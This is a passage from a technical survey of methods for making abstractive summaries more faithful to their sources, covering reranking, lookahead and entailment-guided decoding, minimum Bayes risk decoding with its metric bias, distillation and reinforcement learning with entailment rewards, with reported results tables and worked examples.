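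Ri and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write nine summaries for each input and Qwen2.5-14B grade each one for coverage and faithfulness. They didn't use AlignScore for reranking, only for evaluation, which avoids the circularity of the composite reranker. By AlignScore, the reranked summaries were more faithful than single attempts and than summaries from two methods in which models criticize and revise drafts. The reranked summaries also copied slightly less from the articles than the single attempts did, so the gain did not come from copying.

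The researchers also counted how many points in each summary the articles did and did not support. Summaries from a single attempt averaged 1.34 supported and 0.77 unsupported points, while reranked summaries averaged 1.54 and 0.74. Faithfulness, which the study defines as the proportion of supported points, rose almost entirely because the chosen summaries included more of what the articles argue. The number of unsupported points per summary hardly changed.

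## Can the score guide the search while the summary is being written?

A reranker can't help if all ten finished candidates contain the same wrong year. A score applied during the search could steer the summarizer away from the wrong year before it writes the rest of the sentence. This is difficult because entailment models and QA-based scorers are designed for whole sentences, while a summarizer writes one token at a time.

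### Why unfinished text is hard to score

Suppose a partial summary of the bridge story reads "The council will close Mill Road bridge until". This fragment doesn't yet make a claim that a source could support or contradict. A question generator could produce questions about the council or the bridge, but not about the incorrect date that comes next.

*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) covers such cases by defining a fragment as entailed if the source would entail some sensible completion of it. So "until" is still acceptable, because the sentence could continue "until the work ends", but "until June" is not.

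Ordinary scorers handle fragments badly. Harary and colleagues tested how well an entailment model trained on complete texts detects unfaithful fragments. On fragments shorter than about a third of a sentence, its F1 (the harmonic mean of the share of its warnings that are right and the share of errors it catches) was 4.9 percent. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how reliably a strong entailment model ranks supported passages of a summary above unsupported ones, on a scale where 50 is chance. The model scored 76.6 on passages with meaningful boundaries and 57.1 on arbitrary eight-token windows. However, some of those windows mix supported and unsupported words, which makes the task harder for any detector.

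### Lookahead

Wan and colleagues avoid the problem by finishing the summary before scoring it. Their method, lookahead, repeats four steps for each new token.

1. Take the five most probable next tokens.
2. For each of them, let the summarizer complete the summary, usually by greedy decoding.
3. Score each completed summary against the source.
4. Add the weighted score to the log-probability, keep the token with the highest total, and throw the completions away.

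With beam search, step 4 keeps the best $k$ partial summaries instead of one. The formula is

$$f(y_t) = \log P(y_{1:t} \mid x) + w \cdot \max_{y' \in L(y_{1:t})} h(y', x)$$

where $y_{1:t}$ is the partial summary including the new token, $L(y_{1:t})$ is the set of its completions, $h$ is the scorer and $w$ is the weight. Greedy decoding gives only one completion, so the maximum then has no effect. The first term covers the whole partial summary, but two tokens that follow the same words differ only in their own log-probabilities.

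The researchers chose BS-Fact as $h$, which is quick to compute. It compares words, so it is neither an entailment score nor a QA-based one.

Here is the choice after "The council will close Mill Road bridge". The probabilities and scores are invented, but the weight of 55 is the one the researchers used on XSum. The totals leave out the log-probability of the earlier words, which is the same for both options.

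| Next token | Probability | Log-probability | Completion | BS-Fact | 55 × BS-Fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| until | 0.50 | −0.69 | "…until June." | 0.88 | 48.40 | 47.71 |
| for | 0.30 | −1.20 | "…for repairs." | 0.92 | 50.60 | 49.40 |

Lookahead writes "for" where greedy decoding would write "until". BS-Fact varies very little between summaries, so the large weight has less effect than its size suggests. A difference of 0.01 in the score is enough to outweigh a token 1.7 times as probable.

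Lookahead scores a fragment by how this particular summarizer would continue it. In the example, "until" scores lower because the summarizer would go on to write "June", although a faithful continuation exists. Harary and colleagues regard this as noise, since an error in the guessed continuation counts against a fragment that is still sound. But avoiding a word is sensible if the summarizer is likely to continue badly after it.

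BS-Fact guided the search better when it scored a completed version of the summary instead of the unfinished text. When Wan and colleagues used it during greedy decoding on XSum, scoring the unfinished text lowered the DAE error rate only from 65.35 to 64.06 percent, while scoring completions lowered it to 60.46 percent.

### Results on XSum

The table gives the main results for BART, in percent. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with the reference.

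| Decoding | ROUGE-L | BS-Fact | FactCC | DAE error (lower is better) | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 36.16 | 89.28 | 23.53 | 65.35 | 36.51 |
| Greedy with lookahead | 36.25 | 89.71 | 24.21 | 60.46 | 37.17 |
| Beam search | 37.11 | 89.45 | 22.97 | 63.49 | 37.05 |
| Beam search, composite reranking | 36.42 | 89.79 | 40.11 | 51.48 | 40.10 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 35.27 | 90.78 | 23.38 | 50.04 | 39.24 |
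| Beam search, lookahead and reranking | 34.71 | 90.78 | 38.86 | 41.04 | 41.94 |

Only BS-Fact guided the search, so the last three columns are nearly a held-out test of lookahead without reranking. They are not fully held out because the researchers chose the weight by the average of all the metrics on development data. DAE and QuestEval scores improved clearly, but FactCC scores hardly changed.

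Reranking finished candidates by BS-Fact alone had cut the DAE error rate to 56.33 percent. Using the same scorer during the search cut it to 50.04 percent, nearly twice the reduction. This is slightly below 50.82 percent, the lowest rate that any choice among the ten ordinary beam candidates could have reached, so lookahead must have found summaries that were not in that pool.

On XSum, ROUGE-L fell from 37.11 to 35.27. Wan and colleagues point to unsupported details in the XSum references, which a more faithful summary will not reproduce. That is probably part of the reason, but ROUGE-L also fell on CNN/DailyMail, from 29.99 to 28.66, where the references are much better supported. Copying may also contribute, because BS-Fact is highest when every word has a close match in the source. On 200 XSum articles, a measure of abstractiveness fell by about 7 percent compared with beam search, while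 the share of summaries that human raters found free of errors rose by 30 percent. Giving abstractiveness a quarter of the weight in $h$ recovered some of the loss but slightly reduced faithfulness.

### The cost of looking ahead

Greedy decoding took 0.39 seconds per summary, beam search with reranking 0.77, and lookahead 3.00. The timed version of lookahead had a DAE error rate of 52.50 percent, so its configuration apparently differed slightly from the one in the table above, and 3.00 seconds may be an underestimate. Elsewhere the paper reports 33 hours for lookahead on XSum and about 4 for ordinary beam search. Most of this work goes into completions that are then discarded. Even with greedy decoding, generating five completions per token means discarding more than a hundred for a 23-word summary.

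An independent test found a similar benefit but even slower decoding. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, added lookahead to greedy decoding with Flan-T5, a general language model that they did not fine-tune on these datasets. AlignScore, which was not used in the search, rose from 0.723 to 0.767 on XSum and from 0.840 to 0.874 on CNN/DailyMail. But generating 5,000 summaries of articles from a third dataset, Newsroom, took 108 hours, or 78 seconds each. Looking ahead only at every eighth token would be much faster, but it lost almost all of the gain on XSum, where AlignScore reached only 0.727.

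Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that takes less computation than lookahead and needs no faithfulness scorer. If the next token would have a probability below 0.2, the method deletes the token before it and tries another. In their example, the source describes life with a dog. A summary that begins "I live in" has to name a place, and since the source mentions none, every place is improbable. Deleting "in" lets the model write "I live with my dog". A version that also rejects tokens unlike any word in the source scored 0.791 on XSum, higher than lookahead. The second check favours the source's vocabulary, so some of the improvement may come from copying, but the result does suggest that a summarizer's own uncertainty provides much of the information that lookahead needs far more computation to obtain.

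### Training a student on the selected summaries

Distillation moves the cost from use to training. A slow procedure, the teacher, writes summaries of the training articles, and a second model, the student, learns to reproduce them. Wan and colleagues kept the original references as well, so the student minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{XE}}(y_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{XE}}(y_{\text{teacher}})$$

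Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{XE}}$ is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which falls as the student makes the given summary more probable. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. After training, the student decodes greedily, without a scorer or candidates.

| XSum | DAE error | QuestEval | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, greedy | 65.35 | 36.51 | 0.39 |
| Teacher: reranking by BS-Fact | 56.33 | 37.98 | 0.77 |
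| Its student | 58.78 | 37.46 | 0.47 |
| Teacher: lookahead | 52.50 | 38.72 | 3.00 |
| Its student | 58.02 | 37.89 | 0.49 |

Both students are much better than a model with standard training and run at nearly the same speed. The lookahead teacher beats the reranking teacher by almost four points of DAE error, but its student beats the reranking student by less than one. On eight graphics processors, writing the training summaries took ten hours with lookahead and three hours with reranking. Reranking therefore looks like the better choice for a developer who plans to distil anyway.

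The procedure can also repeat. The researchers reranked the student's own candidates to make training summaries for a new student, and went through five such rounds. Every student in this table decodes greedily:

| XSum | ROUGE-L | BS-Fact | DAE error | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 36.46 | 90.15 | 56.33 | 37.98 |
| Round 1 | 36.59 | 89.80 | 58.78 | 37.46 |
| Round 2 | 35.95 | 90.16 | 54.01 | 38.10 |
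| Round 3 | 35.09 | 90.48 | 50.66 | 38.86 |
| Round 4 | 34.32 | 90.81 | 47.83 | 39.64 |
| Round 5 | 33.60 | 91.11 | 45.85 | 40.39 |

The first teacher's results match those of reranking by BS-Fact alone, so QuestEval and DAE appear to have had no part in the selection. The steady improvement in both scores, even as ROUGE-L falls, is evidence that the students learned something more general than the quirks of BS-Fact.

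It is less clear what the students learned. All three scorers give copied text high scores, and the paper reports neither abstractiveness nor human ratings for these students. The decline in ROUGE-L could mean that the summaries contain fewer of the references' unsupported details, more copied text, or less of the important content. QuestEval partly measures coverage, which is weak evidence against the last explanation. Neither trend had levelled off by the fifth round, so the scores alone don't show when to stop.

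### Guiding beam search by entailment

A few months before lookahead appeared, Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, had built a similar method around an entailment model. At each step it extends a partial summary with twice as many tokens as there are beams, completes each version greedily, and computes the probability $P_{\text{entail}}$ that the article entails the result. It then averages this with the summarizer's own probability $P$ for the token,

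$$P_{\text{weighted}} = (1-\alpha)\,P + \alpha\,P_{\text{entail}}$$

and ranks the beams by the accumulated totals.

The researchers noticed that greedy decoding often finished different fragments with much the same words, which made the completions little help in choosing a token. They therefore shifted the summarizer's attention toward parts of the article related to each fragment, and applied the entailment score only once a summary had reached a minimum length. In their example from XSum, all five beams from ordinary decoding described the tennis player Venus Williams as having died in a car crash. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the beams correctly described another person's death.

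The automatic results were mixed. On XSum, one version of SummaC rose from −0.358 to −0.279, while the other scores changed little or moved in conflicting directions. On CNN/DailyMail, all four scores fell, including FactCC from 0.352 to about 0.22. Sridhar and Visser blame the scorers, and their four raters did rate the method's summaries slightly more faithful on average over 50 articles from both datasets. It seems at least as likely that the entailment model guided the search poorly, because the method gives it a whole article and a whole summary. Kryściński and colleagues had found such a model barely better than guessing in that setting, and CNN/DailyMail summaries run to several sentences.

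### Steering large language models

Later methods score the text written so far, or short pieces of it. In *KCTS*, Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to find the point where a text first goes wrong, using examples in which tokens before the first unsupported one are labelled 1 and the rest 0. They made these examples by cutting a reference off at a random point and having a language model continue it from a different document. The classifier then guides a tree search over possible continuations, so the search doesn't have to complete each one.

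Chuang and colleagues instead had LLaMA-2-7B sample eight continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one that a detector scored highest, and repeated this until the summary was complete. GPT-4o judged 49.0 percent of the XSum summaries correct with greedy decoding and 59.0 percent with guidance from an entailment model trained on about 731,000 examples. With a weaker entailment model, trained on only about 1,000 examples, the figure fell to 44.1 percent, below greedy decoding. Guidance also worked without an entailment model: a simple classifier based only on how much attention LLaMA pays to the source relative to its own output reached 58.6 percent.

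In the most thorough recent experiment, Harary and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter entailment model on summary fragments. GPT-4 marked the first unsupported words in a set of unfaithful summaries. Everything before those words became a positive example, and everything after them became a negative one. On the shortest fragments, F1 rose from 4.9 to 27.0 percent, which is still low.

During decoding, this model gives each likely next token a probability $p$ that the source entails the text so far. If $p$ is below 0.5, the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) changes by

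$$\lambda \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

with $\lambda = 5$. At $p = 0.4$ this makes the token about eight times less likely relative to the others, and at $p = 0.1$ it all but rules it out. Tokens above 0.5 keep their logits. In early trials the researchers had also rewarded high values of $p$, and the summaries got visibly worse.

These results are for three sizes of LLaMA on XSum. MiniCheck gives the percentage of summary sentences that the article supports, and GPT-4.1 grades faithfulness from 1 to 5.

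| Model and decoding | MiniCheck | GPT-4.1 grade | ROUGE-L | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary | 66.7 | 2.53 | 14.4 | 1.74 |
| 1B, lookahead | 70.9 | 3.03 | 12.8 | 114.1 |
| 1B, fragment scoring | 74.8 | 3.13 | 13.6 | 4.84 |
| 3B, ordinary | 76.2 | 3.34 | 14.3 | 3.10 |
| 3B, fragment scoring | 82.4 | 3.59 | 14.1 | 5.43 |
| 8B, ordinary | 81.5 | 3.63 | 14.9 | 5.30 |
| 8B, fragment scoring | 87.0 | 3.84 | 14.5 | 7.23 |

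Fragment scoring beat lookahead and took a small fraction of the time. The researchers tuned its threshold on MiniCheck, which gives it an advantage on that metric, but its summaries also got better grades from GPT-4.1. They did not collect human ratings of the summaries.

Training the entailment model on fragments mattered most for the strongest summarizer. When the entailment model was trained only on complete texts, using it to score fragments still raised the 1B model's MiniCheck score to 72.4, but it lowered the 8B model's from 81.5 to 79.7.

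The obvious alternative to guiding the search is to use a larger summarizer. The unguided 3B model was more faithful and faster than the guided 1B model. The guided 3B model roughly matched the unguided 8B model on XSum in the same time and with half the memory, but on CNN/DailyMail its MiniCheck score was about two points lower. Guidance requires access to the model's logits, which many commercial services do not provide.

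Ordinary beam search is still a first step that takes little compute with such models. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, the first beam search candidate had a higher AlignScore than greedy decoding for every model and dataset tested, by 0.7 to 2.5 points for LLaMA and DeepSeek.

*Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends entailment-guided search to question answering from retrieved documents. Its reward matches each sentence of an answer with its best-supporting passage, much as SummaC does for summaries, and heavily penalizes contradictions. On MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several documents, the system answered 22.7 percent of questions exactly right, compared with 18.2 percent for the strongest earlier system. The system also selects its documents in a new way, so the improvement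 can't be attributed to the search alone.

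## What does agreement among a model's own samples add?

Most of the methods so far use a scorer to check a summary against its source. The summarizer's other outputs are also evidence. If it writes twenty summaries of the bridge story and only one gives June as the end date for the work, June is probably a guess. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding applies this idea by sampling several outputs and returning the one that agrees best, on average, with the others. Researchers first used the method in speech recognition and machine translation, and most of the evidence about it still comes from translation.

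### The case against the most probable output

Beam search tries to find the most probable output. Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that in translation this output is close to arbitrary. They drew 1,000 random samples for each test sentence. For translation between English and German, the distinct translations in those samples together covered only 7 to 9 percent of the total probability on average. For Nepali and Sinhala, where the models had little training data, they covered less than 1 percent. The beam search output was missing from the 1,000 samples for more than half of the English and German test sentences.

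A correct translation can take many forms, and each form gets a small share of the probability. A bad output that has only one form can then be more probable than any of them. The extreme case is an empty translation, which earlier work had found is often the most probable output. Yet when it appeared among the 1,000 samples, it appeared only about once.

### Expected utility and its estimate

MBR decoding needs a utility function $u(y, r)$, which measures how well a candidate $y$ agrees with a reference $r$. If the true reference were available, the best choice would be the candidate with the highest utility. It isn't, so MBR treats the model's own probabilities as a guess about what the reference might be, and averages over them:

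$$U(y) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[u(y, r)\right] = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, u(y, r)$$

The "risk" in the name is the expected loss, which is the same quantity with a minus sign. If $u$ is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, the sum reduces to $p(y \mid x)$, and the method returns the most probable output. A more lenient utility lets outputs with different wording raise each other's scores.

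The sum runs over every possible text, so in practice MBR estimates it. The model writes $R$ samples $r_1, \dots, r_R$, which act as stand-in references, and the rule picks from a pool of candidates $C$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} u(y, r_j)$$

The formula doesn't need explicit probabilities because a more probable text appears more often among the samples. In the simplest version, the same $n$ samples serve as both candidates and stand-in references, which requires $n^2$ comparisons, or 256 for 16 samples and 16,384 for 128. Reranking with a source-based scorer requires only $n$ evaluations. The difference in compute is large when every comparison runs a neural network.

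Eikema and Aziz tested MBR with 30 samples, using METEOR, a measure based on matching words, as both utility and evaluation. On the test sentences, MBR scored 34.4 for English and German, below beam search at 37.1, and 26.0 for the two low-resource languages, above beam search at 24.3. Choosing the best of the 30 samples by comparing them with the reference would have scored 38.3 and 28.9, so the samples contained better translations than the ones MBR chose.

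### A worked example

Suppose the summarizer samples these four summaries of the bridge story:

1. Mill Road bridge will close for repairs.
2. The council will close Mill Road bridge for repairs.
3. Mill Road bridge will shut for repairs.
4. Mill Road bridge will close until June.

The utility here is F1 word overlap. Summaries 1 and 4 each have seven words and share five, so their utility is 5/7, or 0.71. The table excludes comparisons of a summary with itself because they would add the same amount to every total.

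| Candidate | With 1 | With 2 | With 3 | With 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.88 | | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.75 | | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.57 | | 0.64 |

Summary 1 wins, and summary 4, with its invented date, comes last. The comparison never consulted the article.

If "on Tuesday" replaces "for repairs" in the first three summaries, and "for repairs" replaces "until June" in the fourth, only the fourth is faithful. The other three share the same misreading, since the source gives Tuesday as the day the council voted and gives no date for the closure. Each pair of summaries still has as many matching words as before, so the figures in the table don't change. "Mill Road bridge will close on Tuesday" ranks first with 0.82, and the faithful summary ranks last with 0.64.

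Translation experiments confirm the first half of this. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found that MBR returned fewer outputs that had almost nothing in common with the reference than beam search did, because such outputs get low utility from the other samples. They also corrupted the training data so that some translations repeated the source sentence. With about 10 percent of such copies in training, beam search copied the source in around half of its outputs and MBR in less than a tenth. A wrong date in an otherwise sound summary is a much subtler failure than these, and changes the word overlap only a little.

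### Beyond translation

*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) points out that several popular techniques are MBR under other names. One is self-consistency, in which a language model works through a question several times and returns its most frequent final answer. This is MBR with a utility of 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they don't. The paper also counts "crowd sampling" as MBR. That method, from *Follow the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky, 2023), samples outputs for a range of text generation tasks and compares them with a neural similarity measure instead of requiring an exact match.

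Bertsch and colleagues tested MBR for summarization on CNN/DailyMail with BART, using separate samples as stand-in references and as candidates. The references should represent everything the model might write, so they drew 30 directly from its probabilities. Candidates should be good, so they drew another 30 at a lower temperature, which favours probable tokens. With ROUGE-1 as the utility, MBR scored 46.89 on ROUGE-1, against 43.98 for greedy decoding and 43.16 for beam search with five beams. BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, also rose slightly, but neither metric measures faithfulness. An earlier study with the same model and data drew its candidates differently, included the stand-in references among them, and found MBR worse than beam search.

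The best recent figures on how often a model's samples share a mistake come from question answering. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. In 77 percent of cases, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less, but the model was about as accurate. Across models and tests, higher agreement was weakly associated with higher accuracy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) adds that models that reason before answering make their errors more consistently.

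A summarizer is given the source, so these rates may not carry over, but both kinds of error do occur in summaries. When a model guesses a first name that the article omits, its guesses will tend to differ from sample to sample. In Sridhar and Visser's Venus Williams example, though, all five beams shared the same error, so a vote among them could not have corrected it. Beams do resemble each other more than independent samples do.

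### Metric bias

The utility function also determines what counts as agreement, so it biases which outputs MBR selects. Müller and Sennrich found no utility that was best on every evaluation metric. Each metric gave its highest scores to translations selected with that metric or a closely related one. The utility also affected length. German-French references averaged 20.2 tokens. Translations averaged 20.9 tokens when selected with a version of chrF (a measure of shared character sequences) that rewards completeness, and 18.0 with a version that penalizes extra material.

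Metric bias is this tendency of MBR output to score best on the metric used to select it. It would be harmless if the other metrics measured quality accurately, but Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) found in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that they often do not. The researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each text and selected among them with many different metrics, including MetricX, XCOMET and BLEURT, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. These are some of their results, averaged over 14 language pairs.

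| Selected by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Every metric prefers its own selection. MetricX and XCOMET also approve of each other's choices, which looks like independent confirmation of a real gain.

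When human raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, selection by a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. For Chinese to English, the translations chosen with MetricX were significantly worse. Accuracy errors may explain this. On Chinese user reviews, selection with MetricX cut the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36.

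In one passage, a customer asks whether a parcel has been shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet and can go out in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock, and XCOMET-XXL gave this translation a perfect score. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because a utility such as MetricX compares a translation only with the other samples, so a fluent error that many samples share gets chosen, as in the changed bridge example. That can't be the whole explanation, because metrics that compare each translation with the source instead did no better in the human evaluation. Optimizing any one metric seems to favor translations with errors that the metric misses.

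Kovacs and colleagues mix utilities by having each metric rank all 128 samples and choosing the sample with the best average rank. In the parcel example, two other metrics scored the out-of-stock translation below the greedy one, and the mixture chose a correct translation. Overall, the best mixture made significantly fewer or less serious errors than greedy decoding, and it was the best system in five of the six language pairs. Raters in earlier studies had preferred MBR with a single metric, but Kovacs and colleagues think those gains came mostly from fluency, where newer models have little room to improve. Their own study had one rater per translation, so they couldn't measure how far raters would have agreed.

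Later work in translation found the same problem with LLM judges. When Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, used the judge Prometheus 2 as the utility for Chinese-to-English translation, the Prometheus 2 score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET, a translation metric, fell from 81.58 to 80.78. They also found that selecting with one metric inflates the scores of related ones. To correct for this, they learn from systems that did no such selection what score the utility metric would normally give a translation, given its scores on the other metrics, and replace the inflated score with this prediction. The organizers of the main annual translation competition, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), now caution in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use MBR or reranking, and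 that a human evaluation will replace it.

A held-out scorer is therefore a weaker check than it sounds if it resembles the scorer that made the selection.

### Combining agreement with a check against the source

If a model's samples can share a mistake, an obvious addition is a scorer that uses the source document. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* combines agreement among samples with such a scorer in a method called ConSUM.

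1. The summarizer writes 16 candidates. It also writes 64 stand-in references by epsilon sampling, which draws tokens at random but excludes any with a probability below 0.02.
2. MENLI, a metric built on an entailment model, compares each candidate with each stand-in reference. The utility is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, and its average over the 64 references is the consensus score.
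3. A source-based scorer, either FENICE or FIZZ, compares each candidate with the article. Both split the summary into small claims and check each claim by entailment.
4. The method rescales both scores to z-scores (the distance from the average in standard deviations) and returns the candidate with the highest weighted sum:

$$0.75\, z_{\text{consensus}} + 0.25\, z_{\text{source}}$$

This takes 1,024 MENLI comparisons per article. In preliminary tests, factuality scores kept rising as the researchers added stand-in references, and separate samples worked better as references than the candidates themselves. When the same samples served as both candidates and references, factuality scores on XSum fell once the pool grew beyond 32.

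The table gives FIZZ scores for the version that uses FENICE as its source-based scorer, so FIZZ did not affect the selection. "No selection" is the summary that each decoding method produces on its own, and "best possible" is the candidate with the highest FIZZ score. The rows for epsilon sampling and diverse beam search average the scores of three fine-tuned summarizers, BART, PEGASUS and T5. Llama-3 used nucleus sampling.

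| Dataset and candidates | No selection | Source-based scorer only | 75:25 mix | Consensus only | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, epsilon sampling | 39.36 | 55.83 | 52.44 | 47.26 | 84.22 |
| CNN/DailyMail, diverse beam search | 68.44 | 68.89 | 65.85 | 60.60 | 92.69 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama-3 | 24.98 | 31.12 | 28.50 | 24.73 | 55.71 |
| XSum, epsilon sampling | 16.91 | 28.84 | 27.79 | 26.21 | 51.10 |
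| XSum, diverse beam search | 25.05 | 33.23 | 27.51 | 22.90 | 58.15 |
| XSum, Llama-3 | 22.11 | 27.38 | 24.35 | 21.42 | 50.80 |

Selecting by agreement alone helps a lot with epsilon sampling, where a single random sample is often poor and the consensus avoids the worst ones. With the other two kinds of candidates it lowers the score slightly, or clearly for diverse beam search on CNN/DailyMail. Combining the consensus score with the source-based scorer gives better results than no selection in five of the six rows, but the source-based scorer alone does better than the combination in every row.

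Swapping the roles of the two source-based scorers gives a more favorable result. When FIZZ helps to select summaries and FENICE evaluates them, adding the consensus score raises the FENICE score for epsilon sampling on XSum from 64.70 to 66.68, but makes almost no difference for Llama-3. Whether agreement adds anything to a check against the source therefore depends on which scorer is used for selection and which for evaluation, and the benefit is small at best. The human ratings, from 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, also differ little between the combined score and no selection.

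The paper reports gains on most of its factuality metrics, a more favourable result than this table shows. Three of those metrics are versions of MENLI that compare the summary with the dataset's reference. One of them is the utility itself, which the paper leaves out for selection by consensus alone. The other two use the same entailment model. With epsilon sampling on CNN/DailyMail, the mix raised MENLI's entailment score from 4.46 to 10.44, and consensus alone raised it to 11.29, the highest of any method. On FIZZ, however, consensus alone was the weakest of the three selection methods, a contrast that metric bias would produce.

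The large gains with epsilon sampling also start from low scores. Ordinary beam search, with no selection, had a FIZZ score of 72.28 on CNN/DailyMail, far above the 52.44 that ConSUM reached with random samples. Some of this difference may come from length, because T5's summaries averaged 21 tokens with beam search and 89 with sampling. On XSum, where T5's lengths were closer, beam search scored 25.78 and ConSUM with random samples scored slightly higher, at 27.79.

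MENLI slightly favours longer summaries, which the researchers call surprising. The direction of entailment may explain this. In the paper's settings, the candidate appears to be the premise and the stand-in reference the hypothesis. A candidate then scores well if it implies the content of the other samples, and a longer one can imply more. This would also weaken the protection against errors that appear in only one sample. "Mill Road bridge will close for repairs until June" implies "Mill Road bridge will close for repairs", so the invented date would not lower the candidate's score in that comparison. Reversing the direction would penalize the date, but it would also favour short summaries that contain very little information.

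The scores in the table's last column, which the paper calls the oracle, are far above those of every method. With epsilon sampling on CNN/DailyMail, the best of the 16 candidates averaged 84.22, while the candidates chosen by the mix averaged 52.44. Part of this gap exists only because the oracle selects and evaluates with the same scorer. The rest comes from better summaries that the model had already written but that neither agreement nor the source-based scorer selected.

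## How does reinforcement learning with an entailment reward work, and what does it change?

Reranking and MBR decoding don't change the summarizer, so they have to score a new pool of candidates for every article. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the summarizer's weights. Like reinforcement learning, distillation moves the extra computation into training, but its student only learns to imitate good summaries. Reinforcement learning also makes bad summaries less probable.

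### Policy gradients

Standard training follows a gradient: it works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An entailment score doesn't allow this directly. A summary is a string of discrete tokens, and a small change in the weights alters how probable each summary is, not how well the source supports it. Policy-gradient methods therefore work on the probabilities. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model in training.) The gradient of the average score is

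$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[s(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[s(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

and samples are enough to estimate the right-hand side. The model writes a summary, and the update makes that summary more probable in proportion to its score. This is the REINFORCE algorithm.

An entailment probability is never negative, so this update would increase the probability of every summary the model samples, with a stronger push for those that score higher. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from each summary's score. The update then makes summaries above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged but can make individual gradient estimates much less noisy.

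In the bridge example, candidates A and B had entailment scores of 0.965 and 0.53. Subtracting their average as the baseline gives A a reward of +0.22 and B a reward of −0.22. The log-probability of a summary is a sum over its tokens, so the update favors every token of A and disfavors every token of B, with the same weight on each token. Both candidates begin with "The council will close Mill Road bridge for repairs", so the updates for that sentence cancel. Training therefore makes "Buses will use Station Street" more probable and "The work will end in June" less probable.

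If the model had sampled only B and compared it with the same baseline, the correct first sentence would have become less probable too. The method relies on many samples to identify which tokens lowered the reward.

### Entailment rewards in 2018

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used reinforcement learning with an entailment reward to train a summarizer on CNN/DailyMail. Their baseline was the score of the current model's greedy-decoded summary, so a sampled summary gained probability only if it scored higher than that one. They mixed the reinforcement learning loss with the standard training loss to keep the text readable.

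Pasunuru and Bansal's entailment reward used the reference summary, not the article, as the premise and each generated sentence as a hypothesis, then averaged the entailment probabilities. The full article had worked less well as a premise, probably because entailment models of the time had not been trained on such long texts. They reasoned that the article entails the reference, so it must also entail whatever the reference entails. This reasoning holds only if the reference is faithful. A sentence that the article supports can also score low because the reference leaves that fact out, so the reward measures agreement with the editor's choice of content as well as faithfulness.

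Very short sentences got misleadingly high scores, so the reward included a length factor, the number of tokens in the generated summary divided by the number in the reference. A second reward measured salience (how important the content is) with a version of ROUGE that gave more weight to words that a separate model predicted to be important. Training alternated between the two rewards from batch to batch, which avoided having to choose weights for a sum.

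With both rewards, ROUGE-L rose from 36.07 to 37.10. The effect on entailment was small. The average entailment score was 27.21 percent after standard training, 28.23 with plain ROUGE as the reward and 28.98 with the entailment reward, so plain ROUGE alone produced more than half of the gain. Crowdworkers preferred the new system's summaries to an older system's in 55 of 100 cases and the older system's in 34, but they were judging "relevance", which the instructions defined as a mix of importance, correctness and lack of repetition. The study did not measure correctness separately.

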